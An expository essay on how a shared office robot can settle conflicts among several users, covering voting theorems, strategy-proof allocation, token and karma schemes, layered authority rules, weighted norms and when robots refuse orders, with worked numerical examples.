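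An office can often avoid majority cycles by asking a question whose options fall in a natural order, such as times of day. Suppose quiet hours start at 9:00 and nine people vote on when they should end. Four want no quiet hours, three want quiet until 10:00, and two want it until noon. If each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, their preferences are *single-peaked*, and majority voting cannot produce a cycle. In this vote, 10:00 beats no quiet hours by five to four and beats noon by seven to two. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that when three people's rankings of three options produce a cycle, no way of lining up the options makes all three rankings single-peaked.

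Asking "until when?" is therefore safer than asking "which part of the day?", but it could still produce a cycle if enough people prefer either extreme to a compromise. For example, somebody who needs three unbroken hours might want quiet until noon, but prefer no quiet hours to quiet until 10:00, which would be too short to be useful.

### When a false vote pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about honesty. It concerns procedures that pick a winner from people's rankings, without necessarily ranking the other options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently that no such procedure satisfies all of these conditions:

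- *Universal domain*: it accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual rankings.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person always gets an outcome they like at least as much as any other that the procedure can produce.
- *Range*: at least three different options can win.
- *Resoluteness*: there is always exactly one winner.
- *Strategy-proofness*: nobody can ever get an outcome they strictly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

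Suppose each of the nine voters names one option and the most popular wins. "No quiet hours" wins with four votes. But if the two people who want quiet until noon vote for 10:00 instead, 10:00 wins by five to four, which they both prefer to having no quiet hours. One switch would be enough if ties went to the quieter option. Some philosophers see little wrong with such strategic voting, since the voters do prefer the compromise to what they would otherwise get.

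Averaging people's requests rewards exaggeration. Nine people each request a time for quiet hours to end, with 9:00 meaning no quiet hours, and the average is 10:00. One person who wants noon can move the average to 10:33 by asking for 5 p.m. The median, which is the fifth of the nine requests in order, stays at 10:00. Choosing the median gives nobody a reason to lie if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favorite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that nearly every voting rule can sometimes reward lying, doesn't apply here because it assumes people might rank the options in any order. It also doesn't apply to a vote between only two options.

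The theorem shows that a voter could sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, but not how often this happens or whether anyone would do it. To benefit, a voter has to know roughly how the others will vote and work out the best response, and either may be too difficult in a large election. Nine colleagues who eat lunch together may know each other's views well, and with three options they can do the calculation on paper.

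Ratings don't solve the problem, because a more general theorem of Gibbard's also covers them. In the parcel example, the robot waits under the Nash product. But if Chen lowers his rating for waiting from 4 to 2, the product for waiting falls to 500, and the robot moves his parcel now.

### Losing the same vote every day

If Maya, Omar, Chen and Dara face the same choice every morning and settle it by majority vote, moving the parcel at once wins by three to one each time, and after 20 working days Dara has lost 20 votes. The rule still meets May's condition that voters be treated alike, which requires only that swapping the names on the ballots would not change the result. It doesn't guarantee that each person will win some of the votes. Maximising the sum each morning treats Dara no better, because moving wins by 29 to 24 every time.

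These defeats can fall on the same person day after day instead of evening out, because the causes of conflict over a robot often don't change. Dara's door, for example, is on the parcel route every morning.

Applying max-min each morning protects Dara but leaves all four people worse off than they could be. The robot takes the slow detour every day, and each person gets 5. If it instead waited on three mornings out of five and moved at once on the other two, Maya and Omar would average 6.6, and Chen and Dara 6.4. A rule that treats each morning separately cannot produce this arrangement, because the gain comes from varying the choice across mornings. The robot would have to keep a record of past decisions, which can also reward people who exaggerate their needs.

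### Learning wishes from what people do

In the methods so far, people give the robot their ratings or rankings. Fickinger and colleagues model a robot with several principals as a *multi-principal assistance game*, in which the robot has to work out people's utilities itself. In the version they study most closely, the people act first. The robot then infers what each person values and tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. A common way to do the inference is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means searching for utilities that would make the observed behaviour sensible. If Chen often ran down the corridor with a parcel just before the courier came, the robot could infer that he strongly wants to avoid being late.

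Watching people choose reveals their favourites but not how much they value the other options. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest sum, 0.8, although neither person would choose it. A robot serving one person who always picks their favourite can watch for a while, copy the choice and lose nothing afterwards. If it does the same with several people, it can settle on an inferior option, and its losses then grow for as long as it keeps acting.

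Their proposed remedy is to let people choose in turn and to carry out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Once Maya has had her favourite, she has a reason to name her second choice, then her third, so the robot learns her whole ranking. It still doesn't learn how strong her preferences are, so with *M* options, the best possible total can exceed the total the robot achieves on average by a factor that grows roughly as √(*M* log *M*).

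People can also act in ways that mislead the robot about what they want. Fickinger and colleagues tested this with two simulated people on a five-by-six grid, where the robot pooled their paths to infer a single set of values. The second person did best by acting naturally when the first cared about something they both liked, but did better with a misleading path when the first cared only about something the second was indifferent to. The best way to mislead the robot is to exaggerate a like or dislike, so that the pooled result ends up closer to one's real wishes. Chen could do this by running with parcels that weren't urgent.

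Acting falsely is less attractive if the act itself leaves the person worse off. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. If the other two vote for Maya's second and third choices, an honest vote from her creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice ensures that it wins, so she gains by doing this if she values it at more than 1/3, which is true for one third of all possible sets of values. If Maya also has to live with the option she votes for, whichever option wins, and this matters to her as much as the group's decision, she gains from a false vote for only one ninth of them.

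Honesty is always a person's best strategy when the personal consequences are large enough. In a later version of the grid test, the second person had a reason to be honest only when the weight on their own path was above 100. That threshold depends on the test's units, but the result suggests that the consequences may have to be large, and booking a robot by phone has almost none.

Concern for their reputation could deter people from some exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, would not have learned to make racist remarks from pranksters within a day if it had learned from people's work accounts, where sending an offensive message does the sender some harm. Coworkers who share a robot usually know who sent for it, which may discourage the most blatant exaggeration. However, the model had no human participants, so it does not measure how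 large this effect would be.

### Two of the rules on a shared television

Shared homes offer a more practical test, though they are far from the case of an office robot. In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes*, Chaki and Bouguettaya (2021) consider three residents who want different television channels at eight in the evening. Their system estimates how much each resident likes each channel from how often and at what times they have watched it. Two of the rules they examine are the average, which always makes the same choice as the sum, and least misery.

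Both methods select Channel 1, which the residents score at 19.44, 20 and 16.08, so even the least enthusiastic resident likes it fairly well. Chaki and Bouguettaya reject this choice because nobody had asked for Channel 1 that evening. Their own method calculates an ideal score for each resident from past viewing and current requests, then finds the channels whose scores are closest to those ideals. It recommends Channels 2 and 3, which two of the residents had requested.

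However, all three residents prefer Channel 1 to either of those, judging by their past viewing. The method rejects Channel 1 partly because it treats a score above the ideal as an error, just like a score below it. Whether the recommendation is an improvement depends on how much tonight's request should outweigh months of habit. An office robot would face the same choice if it estimated Chen's wishes from his previous bookings.

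Chaki and Bouguettaya compared the methods on two sets of data. They made the first by merging the records of four people who lived alone, to imitate a shared home, and assigning the television channels at random. The second was film ratings from 602 people in 290 households, with each film treated as a channel. They report that their method gave higher satisfaction than the average or least misery for groups of every size, and that fairness declined as groups grew. Their method was also slower, taking 4.36 seconds on the film data, compared with 1.53 for the average and 2.24 for least misery.

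The random channels don't show what the four residents would have wanted to watch. The film ratings are real opinions, but "satisfaction" is a score calculated from them. The researchers did not ask any household whether it would have accepted the choice.

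## Sharing the robot fairly over weeks when people exaggerate urgency

Suppose Maya and Chen both want the robot every morning, but it has time for only one of them. Each has an important errand worth 8 points on one day in four, and an errand worth 1 point on the other days. Their important days are independent, and an errand the robot doesn't do earns no points.

A coin toss yields an average of 8 × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 2.75 points a day. Always serving the more valuable errand yields an average of (7 × 8 + 9 × 1)/16, or about 4.06, because at least one of the two people has an important errand on 7 days in 16.

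To do this, the robot has to know which errands are important. Suppose the booking page has a button marked "urgent". The robot serves whoever presses it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Pressing raises Chen's chance of being served from a half to certainty if Maya doesn't press, and from zero to a half if she does. He gains either way and loses nothing by pressing. The same is true for Maya, so both should press every day.

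| Who presses | Maya's points a day | Chen's points a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, on important days only | 2.03 | 2.03 | 4.06 |
| Maya on important days, Chen always | 1.00 | 2.41 | 3.41 |
| Both always | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.75 |

Once both people always press the button, the robot learns nothing from it and the result is a coin toss again. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* about any method that relies on people's free reports of urgency.

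If Chen presses every morning of a 20-day month, Maya will know he is exaggerating. But she couldn't fairly accuse him over eight presses, because an honest person with these odds would press eight or more times in about one such month in ten. A robot can check a few kinds of claim, such as a medical emergency, but not whether a parcel matters to Chen. The remedies that use no money therefore either ignore claims of urgency or give people less access to the robot later if they claim urgency today.

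### Taking turns, and counting turns

The simplest remedy is to have the two people alternate days. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the robot doesn't ask how urgent an errand is. Each person gets exactly ten of 20 days, whereas a coin toss could easily give one of them 12 or 13. But the total is still 2.75 points a day, because the turns don't depend on whose errand is important. Alternation also wastes a turn whenever the person whose turn it is has no errand.

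*Dynamic max-min fairness* fixes the second problem and part of the first. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, analyse it for shared resources such as microscopes, computing clusters and "the nice big conference room". It works as follows:

1. Whoever manages the robot gives each person *i* a share *αᵢ*, and the shares add up to 1.
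2. Each day, people say only whether they want the robot.
3. Among those who ask, the robot serves the person with the smallest (*Aᵢ* + 1)/*αᵢ*, where *Aᵢ* is the number of times it has served them before.

With equal shares, the robot serves whoever has had the fewest turns. This discourages people from requesting trivial errands, because each turn lowers their priority for later requests.

The guarantee covers what one person can secure regardless of what everyone else does. Suppose Maya asks only on her important days. Call a day *blocked* if Chen gets the robot and would have got it even if Maya had asked. With equal shares, blocked days can outnumber Maya's turns by at most one, because after that she has priority. Let *b* be the long-run fraction of blocked days. Maya asks on a random quarter of days, so she gets the robot on ¼(1 − *b*) of all days. Since *b* can be at most ¼(1 − *b*),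 it is at most one fifth. She therefore gets the robot for at least four fifths of her important errands, worth at least 8 × ¼ × ⅘ = 1.6 points a day. If she asked every day instead, she could be sure of only 1.38.

Fikioris and colleagues state the general result in terms of *ideal utility*, the most a person could get if they had no competitors but could use the robot only on their share of days. Maya's ideal is 2.25 points, which she would get by using the robot on every important day and on enough ordinary days to make up her half. A person with share *α* can always secure at least 1/(2 − *α*) of their ideal, minus a constant that stops mattering over time. With two equal users, each can secure two thirds, which is 1.5 points for Maya. She can do slightly better, as above, because she knows how often her important errands come up.

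The proof holds only if those errands are unpredictable. If they always fell on Fridays, Chen could save his requests for Fridays and take the robot every other Friday, leaving Maya with half of them instead of four fifths.

The rule also doesn't ensure the best total. If both people ask only on important days, the total is 3.5 points, and the robot stands idle on nine days in 16. If Chen asks every day while Maya asks only on her important days, Maya will always have had fewer turns, so she wins whenever she asks. The total is then 4.06, the maximum, split almost evenly. But Maya could then ask on a third of her ordinary days as well, which would raise her average to nearly 2.25, cut Chen's to about 1.38 and lower the total to about 3.63. If both look after their own interests competently, each gets at least 1.6, so the total can't settle below 3.2.

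Fikioris and colleagues prove that, as the number of users grows, no method can guarantee everyone more than about 63% of their ideal utility under every possible pattern of needs.

### Budgets of tokens

Dynamic max-min fairness limits people to a yes-or-no answer, while a *token budget* also lets them show when a request is urgent. Each person gets a limited stock of credits to spend on priority. In the simplest version, Maya and Chen each get five tokens for 20 working days, and pressing "urgent" uses one. Chen can still lie about urgency, but each lie uses up a token he may want later.

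Economists call this method linking decisions. It works nearly as well as knowing everyone's true needs if the number of tokens matches how often important errands arise. Five tokens is right on average for Maya, but she has seven important errands in some months and three in others. Over many months, she would lack a token for an average of about 0.75 important errands per month. The greater risk is that the manager misjudges how often important errands arise. When Elokda and colleagues simulated users with either half or twice as many tokens as they should have had, about half of the possible improvement over a coin toss disappeared.

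Letting people bid several tokens on one errand removes the need to guess. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a general template, although it is about goods that several people enjoy at once, such as quiet in an office. Each person starts with tokens equal to their share multiplied by the number of rounds. Each round is an ordinary auction with payment in tokens, and a person drops out once their balance could no longer cover the highest possible payment.

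Bidding has guarantees much like those of counting turns. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) reviews earlier work on auctions where the winner pays their own bid, in which a person can secure half of their ideal utility by always bidding the same suitable amount. But if everyone bids this way, somebody can usually gain by bidding differently, so the outcome may not last. The same review describes a method that limits how often each person may ask and adds a complicated lottery. It keeps the guarantee of one half and has a stable outcome in which two equal users would each get three quarters of their ideal utility.

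The newest results concern how much a group loses when everybody bids selfishly. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) shows that the best possible total benefit is at most 1.283 times the total under selfish bidding, so the group keeps at least about 78% of the best total. These results assume that people calculate their bids well, which colleagues booking a robot may not do.

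### Five days with tokens that change hands

Someone who spends a fixed budget of tokens too early has to wait for the next one. *Karma* mechanisms avoid this by passing the winner's tokens to other users. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which two people who want the same thing each make a secret bid, up to the number of tokens they hold. The higher bidder wins and gives the tokens they bid to the loser, and a coin toss settles ties. Each person's balance has a maximum, and the winner gives less if the full amount would take the loser above it.

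Suppose Maya and Chen start with 8 tokens each. Each bids half their tokens, rounded down, when they claim to have an important errand, and nothing otherwise. On Tuesday, Chen falsely claims to have one.

| Day | Maya's errand | Chen's errand | Bids (Maya, Chen) | Served | Balances afterwards (Maya, Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 1 | 4, 0 | Maya | 4, 12 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 6 from Chen, 0 from Maya | Chen | 10, 6 |
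| Wednesday | 8 | 8 | 5, 3 | Maya | 5, 11 |
| Thursday | 1 | 8 | 0, 5 | Chen | 10, 6 |
| Friday | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | Maya, by coin toss | 10, 6 |

The week's errands are worth 26 points, the most the robot could have achieved. Tossing a coin every day would have averaged 19.

Chen's lie got him a trivial errand that he had an even chance of getting anyway, and it lost him the robot on Wednesday. Had he bid nothing on Tuesday, he would still have had 12 tokens to Maya's 4, and his bid of 6 would have beaten her 2. Karma discourages exaggeration in this way, but it doesn't prevent it. Chen was unlucky that both errands were important on Wednesday. That happens on only one day in 16, so a false claim will often go unpunished for some time. And if Maya's errand had been important on Tuesday, Chen's false bid would have beaten her honest bid of 2.

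Censi and colleagues were thinking of self-driving cars meeting at junctions, where the same two cars rarely meet twice. They simulated 200 users who met in random pairs and were urgent half the time. When users valued the next encounter at about 85% of the present one, selfish bidding worked almost as well as a central planner who knew everyone's urgency. Users who ignored the future bid all their tokens whenever they were urgent and did much worse. When all users always bid one token, the result was as inefficient as a coin toss but fairer, because people who had lost before had more tokens left.

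The calculation behind those bids isn't guaranteed to reach an answer in general. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a population large enough to treat as infinite, there is always a pattern of bidding in which nobody gains by changing their own habits and the spread of balances stays the same. It doesn't prove that there is only one such pattern, or that people would learn it. The evidence that the scheme is efficient again comes from simulations of 200 users.

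The paper also compares paying the loser with sharing the payment among everyone. The two work about equally well if users are patient. If users care only about today, paying the loser eventually leaves one person holding all the tokens, and the allocation among the others is random.

### What people did with tokens

The 2024 study by Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each round, the software paired them randomly and anonymously and gave them ten seconds to bid. Everyone began with 9 tokens and could hold at most 18. The tokens that winners gave up were divided equally among the whole group. In half of the groups, winning was worth 9 points one time in four and 1 point otherwise, which is close to Maya and Chen's situation. In the other half, it was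 worth 5 points or 1, equally often. Participants' pay depended on their points.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than a coin toss would have given them on average. The median gain was 9.1% in the groups with rare, important rounds and 5.2% in the others. With values of 9 and 1, always serving the more urgent person would beat a coin toss by 50%, so the typical group got less than a fifth of the possible gain. A 9.1% gain would raise Maya and Chen's total from 2.75 to 3.0 points a day, still far below 4.06.

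The researchers compared the participants tenth by tenth, from the lowest gains to the highest. All but the bottom tenth did better under karma than under random allocation, and 80% did better than they would have by taking turns. Most of the bottom tenth were among the 23 people who had stopped playing. An office would have such people too, and taking turns protects them better, because under karma someone who never learns to bid gets almost nothing.

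The most common mistake was to bid too much in unimportant rounds, so some exaggeration remained even though it used up tokens. Some groups could bid any amount, while others could bid only nothing or half their tokens. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of group. An office could therefore keep its single "urgent" button and have each press bid half of the person's tokens.

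Fixed tokens may work better where people's needs are well known. Elokda and colleagues describe an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm (2012) in which each round had an even chance of being important to a participant. Participants had 20 tokens for 40 rounds, one for each important round they could expect, and came close to the best possible result. Outside the laboratory, food banks in the United States bid for donated food with "shares" that return to the group at the end of each day. Elokda and colleagues report that this system increased both participation and donations.

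None of these trials involved a robot. The participants in the karma experiment also never met, so the experiment did not test how people bid against colleagues they see regularly.

### Fitting the methods to an office

Karma's theory assumes many users, but an office floor may have only four regular ones. When two people pass tokens directly to each other, each can work out the other's balance. If Maya knows that Chen has run out, she can bid one token and win the robot even for a trivial errand. The guarantee for dynamic max-min fairness doesn't require many users, and its worst-case form is slightly stronger for small groups: two thirds of ideal utility for two equal users, four sevenths for four, and close to half for many.

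Long errands make it harder to guarantee everyone a fair share. If the robot can't turn back once it has picked up Chen's parcel, Chen can keep the robot from Maya by sending it on a long errand just before she needs it. Fikioris and colleagues address this by having the robot refuse long errands to anyone who has used a set fraction of their total allowance, even when nobody else is asking. Setting that limit at half the allowance guarantees everyone half of their ideal utility, which is the most any method can achieve in this case. However, it would be hard to explain to Chen why his errand was refused while the robot stood idle.

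Some people will save tokens. In one of the 2022 simulations, the patient half of the users bid slightly less than the impatient half, built up larger balances and got the resource more often. A small tax on balances, shared out equally, reduced the gap. The tax was 0.005*k*² on a balance of *k* tokens, so it took half a token from someone with 10 and two from someone with 20. People can also build up priority when the robot counts turns. If Chen goes on leave for a month while Maya uses the robot 20 times, he comes back with priority on the next 20 days when they both want it.

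People may also pool their tokens. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) analyses credits that users can't save, exchange or transfer, and must spread over several items at once, much as colleagues might divide a weekly allowance among the robot's free slots. The ban on transfers stops Omar from giving Chen his credits, but he could still book the robot in his own name and send it to fetch Chen's parcel. Under dynamic max-min fairness, Maya keeps her guarantee even if everyone else on the floor colludes, because the proof treats all the other users as a single opponent.

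A newcomer raises the same problem as someone back from leave. If Maya and Chen have had 40 turns each and Omar joins with none, he will win every contest until he catches up. Resetting everyone's count to zero fixes this. Fikioris and colleagues show that managers can do so at any time, and that each reset lowers the guarantee by only a small fixed amount. In the example with two users, that amount is less than 3 points, or under half the value of one important errand. Under a fixed token budget, a manager should reset only on dates announced in advance. Otherwise people who saved their tokens lose them, while people who spent early get a fresh supply.

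Sharing the robot fairly is harder when some people have urgent needs more often than others. Elokda and colleagues (2022) simulated a population in which most users had highly urgent needs 10% of the time, but one user in ten had them half the time. A planner who knew everyone's urgency would have let this needier group win 68% of its contests. Under karma it won 44%, less than the 51% won by everybody else. Everyone received the same income of tokens, which gave them roughly equal access, and the needier users had to spread their tokens over a larger number of urgent occasions. Elokda and colleagues regard this as a strength, since it stops people from gaining access by claiming that their needs are always urgent. They add that a designer who wants unequal access can hand out tokens unequally.

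The same equality could harm a colleague with a disability. Suppose Maya can't carry a tray and needs the robot to bring her lunch every day. If the robot serves Chen instead, she misses a meal, whereas he would lose only a few minutes walking to the canteen. Five tokens would cover a quarter of her lunches for the month. Under dynamic max-min fairness, if both ask every day, each gets the robot on a fraction of days equal to their share, so equal shares would bring Maya lunch on half the days. A share of 0.9 would still leave her without lunch one day in ten. She would need a share of 1 to get lunch every day, which amounts to a rule that Maya always goes first.

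None of these studies considers such a case. It might be sensible to reserve the robot for Maya's lunch and share the remaining time by turns or tokens. Whether colleagues would accept that is a question for experiments on unequal help. The arithmetic also can't determine who qualifies for a reservation or a larger share. Fikioris and colleagues assume that somebody has set the shares before the first request arrives.

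## Who has authority over the robot, and over what

Whoever decides how much use of the robot each person gets has authority over it, even if they never send it on an errand. An *authority rule* specifies who decides a given matter. For example, Dara might decide whether the robot enters her room, while the building manager decides whether it runs at night.

Authority over a robot can be divided into narrow powers. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026), a proposal for displays that show who controls a robot, separates the power to command it from the powers to approve an action, interrupt it and hand over control. It also limits each person's control to a scope and a duration. Chen could command a parcel run and Dara could halt it at her door, but neither could hand control to a friend. Home products divide authority much less finely. According to Ruhr-Universität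 Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household*, researchers who surveyed smart-home devices found an administrator or owner role with full rights and, in rare cases, a guest role with different rights. Neither role fits Dara, who wants a say over one door until 10:30.

### Why authority differs from a heavier vote

In the earlier ratings for Chen's parcel, moving it at once beat waiting by 29 points to 24. If the robot counts Dara's ratings twice, waiting wins by 34 to 30. But if three more colleagues want the robot's tray free, and each rates moving at 9 and waiting at 5, as Maya and Omar do, moving wins again by 57 to 49. If Dara instead has authority over the matter, the robot waits however many people disagree.

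The ROGUE planner ranked its users, but an approaching deadline could outweigh a user's rank. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) gives an example of real authority, in which a user tells a small robot to refuse anything Rick asks and to complain instead. The software attaches the speaker's name to every command, so the robot moves when another user asks but tells Rick that it doesn't take orders from him, however urgent his request. On a shared robot, somebody would also have to decide who may give such an instruction, because otherwise Rick could block everyone else before anyone blocked him.

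### Six candidates

*Equal standing* means that nobody's word counts for more than anyone else's, so colleagues settle disputes by voting, taking turns or drawing lots. It suits people with similar jobs and needs, who might resent a ranking. But it gives Maya and Omar as much say over Dara's room as Dara has, and they can outvote her every morning.

*Organisational rank* puts the more senior person's errand first. A manager who is responsible for both Maya's and Chen's work may know which errand matters more, and can settle the dispute in a few seconds. But a senior person's errand may be trivial, and a director's coffee would still go ahead of Omar's visitor. Rank also doesn't resolve conflicts between two people of the same grade in different departments.

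*First come, first served* requires no judgement about people or errands, and anyone can check the order. It works well when errands are short and none is urgent. It fails in the care-home scenario by Stegner and colleagues, where an urgent message would wait behind a water round. They suggest a scheduler that may drop tasks or do only part of them when there are too many, but always completes the critical ones. Staff would settle any conflicts the scheduler couldn't.

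In one variant, the person whose errand is under way decides how the robot treats newcomers. *COMMET* gives a busy home robot four possible responses to a second person: ignore them, pause and talk, switch to their task, or tell the first user and wait for instructions. The robot chooses by predicting what the user would prefer, based on their answers to 20 sample conflicts. If it used Chen's answers and he usually chose "ignore", it would ignore Omar, however urgent his errand.

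Human caregivers already prioritize by *greatest need*. Stegner and Mutlu (2022) observed in *Designing for Caregiving* that staff in a senior living community often left one resident mid-task to help another. The caregivers put help with the toilet ahead of delivering ice water, and answered emergency calls quickly because they couldn't know what had happened. However, people with small requests may wait a long time under this rule, and one caregiver pointed out that small things are "super important" to residents. In an office, colleagues can also exaggerate their needs.

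*Control of the space* gives an occupant the final say over her own room, because she has to put up with the noise and knows things the robot doesn't, such as whether she is on a confidential call. In another fictional scenario from Stegner and colleagues, one caregiver has scheduled a robot to empty a resident's bin, but a second caregiver is using the bin to sort the resident's mail and asks the robot to come back later. The second caregiver knows what is happening in the room, but doesn't own it or outrank the first caregiver. In an open-plan office, it is much harder to say where one person's space ends.

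The building manager's policy lets colleagues see the rules in advance, and it can settle disputes before they begin and protect people who have never used the robot. But the manager may have written a rule mainly to avoid complaints, or may be away when it produces a silly result.

### A layered rule for the office

These rules can work together if each covers a different matter. One arrangement for the floor has four layers.

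| Layer | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law and safety | nobody on the floor can change it | keep fire exits clear |
| Building policy | the manager | reserve the robot for Maya's lunch |
| Rooms | the occupant | no entry to Dara's room before 10:30 |
| Remaining errands | order of requests | earlier bookings keep their time windows |

The robot starts with every action it could take next and narrows the list in layers. It first removes actions that are illegal or unsafe, then those that building policy forbids, then those that conflict with the occupants' wishes. In the last layer, it uses the order of requests to choose among the remaining options, and the office could use CoBot's version of first come, first served for this. A lower layer can never restore an option that a higher one has removed.

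Suppose that at 10:14 Chen asks the robot to collect a box from Dara's room. No law or policy applies, and Dara has said that the robot may not enter before 10:30, so it does something else until then. Neither Chen's courier nor the ratings of everyone else on the floor can change that. But Dara's authority over her room doesn't let her choose whose errand the robot does in the meantime.

The rule doesn't settle whether the robot can use the corridor outside Dara's room. If her authority covers only where the robot goes, the corridor is shared space, and the robot can carry the parcel past her door soon after 10:14. She then has no protection from the noise, which is what bothers her. If her authority covers what reaches her room, she can refuse the noise, and the parcel has to wait. But this would give everybody along the route a veto, and ten occupants who each chose a different quiet half-hour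 could close the corridor for five hours a day.

The manager could settle the matter with a policy on corridor noise, since policy ranks above both the occupants' wishes and the order of requests. But that ranking also lets the manager take away Dara's say over her own room with a policy that robots may enter any room at any time. Unless the law protects their authority, occupants therefore have it only as long as the manager allows.

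### Putting weights on broken rules

Another way to handle the corridor is to let the robot break a rule at a price. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed a method for robots that can't obey all their norms at once. A norm here is a rule about what the robot should do or avoid, and each has a weight. At every time step, the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it costs that norm's weight. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest expected value of

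Σ *γᵗ* *Wₜ*,

where *Wₜ* is the total weight of the norms it suspends at step *t*. The number *γ* is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less than earlier ones.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with *γ* = 0.99. The robot's norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people while they are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to injure people or let them be injured (40,000). In one scenario, the robot is in a room with broken glass, and a person is on the phone in the other room.

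| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the glass and say nothing | over 5,000 |
| Vacuum up the glass, which damages the robot | 200 |
| Interrupt the call with a warning and leave the glass | 103.96 |

The robot interrupts the call. It takes one step to reach the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the floor dirty forever would carry a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

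The choice therefore depends heavily on *γ*. If *γ* were 0.995, the penalty for the permanently dirty floor would be 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less at all. An office manager who chose sensible weights could still get odd results because of *γ*, which looks like a purely technical setting.

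Giving safety a very large weight doesn't give it authority over other goals. At *γ* = 0.99, the robot would accept a one-in-500 chance of injuring somebody, with an expected penalty of 80, to avoid leaving a floor dirty forever, with a penalty of 100. A layered rule that puts safety strictly first would prevent that trade. But a moving robot always has some small chance of hurting someone, so if any risk counted as unsafe, the robot would never move. The rule is usable only if somebody decides how much risk counts as unsafe.

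Kasenberg and Scheutz start from a principle that combines the two approaches by sorting norms into ranked classes and using weights only to compare norms within a class. The program they tested uses only weights, and they leave strict ranking for future work. In the office, the combination would let the manager put the norm against injuring people in a higher class, and weigh corridor noise against late parcels in a lower one.

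The method represents each norm explicitly, so a robot could in principle tell Dara which of her wishes it had set aside. But it would be hard to use with many standing rules, because the robot can keep or suspend each one at each step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. The robot also has to know the relevant probabilities in advance, such as how often people change rooms. The tests included no real people, so they don't show whether the person on the phone would have agreed that the interruption was justified.

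### When the robot says no

An authority rule is of little use if the robot can't refuse an order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting one. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be able to do it now given its other goals. The speaker's role must oblige the robot to comply, and the task must not violate any normative principle. The program combines the last two conditions as

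obl(*φ*) ∧ ¬per(¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*φ*).

The robot adopts a goal if somebody's role obliges it to and nothing permits it to leave the goal undone. A supervisor's wish obliges the robot unless the goal is reserved for an administrator. If a goal might harm anyone, the robot is permitted to leave it undone.

In a demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot to walk forward when there is no support ahead of it. The robot refuses twice, explaining that walking forward is unsafe. The person promises to catch it and repeats the order, and the robot walks. It takes the speaker's word that the promise justifies an exception to the safety rule. In an office, Chen could claim an exception in the same way by saying "Dara won't mind." The robot should accept that exception only from Dara, so it needs to know who may waive each rule as well as who may give each order.

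The two roles don't settle a disagreement between equals. If Maya and Chen are both supervisors and give the robot conflicting orders, both orders create an obligation. Briggs and Scheutz include priority and timing among their five conditions, but give no rule for choosing between two supervisors. Their demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but they left tests with ordinary users for later.

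A robot can be right to refuse an order even when it has only one principal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's real preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The advantage shrinks if the robot has a poor model of what the person cares about, and the paper suggests erring on the side of obedience. Having several principals is a further reason for caution, because if the robot overrides Chen's order, he can't easily tell whether it misjudged his wishes or put Dara's first.

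Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the wording of a refusal also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe commands, includes a scenario in which a supervisor orders a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse while expressing concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. People rate the responses for qualities such as appropriateness and trust. Only one person gives orders in this scenario, so it tests how to refuse a supervisor but not whom to obey when two people disagree.

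### Managers, owners and experts

The closest evidence on rank comes from Stegner and Mutlu's study of seven caregivers, five of whom gave interviews. All but one caregiver wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a nurse manager should program the priorities but caregivers should be able to step in, for instance when six residents are calling and someone has just fallen. Stegner and Mutlu propose that the robot check residents' requests, such as a diabetic resident's request for candy, with a caregiver first. But they didn't interview any residents, whose requests this hierarchy would put last, and the caregivers had seen only pictures of robots.

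Who owns the robot also affects whether people think it should obey. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports an online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative with 325 responses. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, orders a drink against her doctor's advice. In the other, a severely obese man who has had a stroke asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

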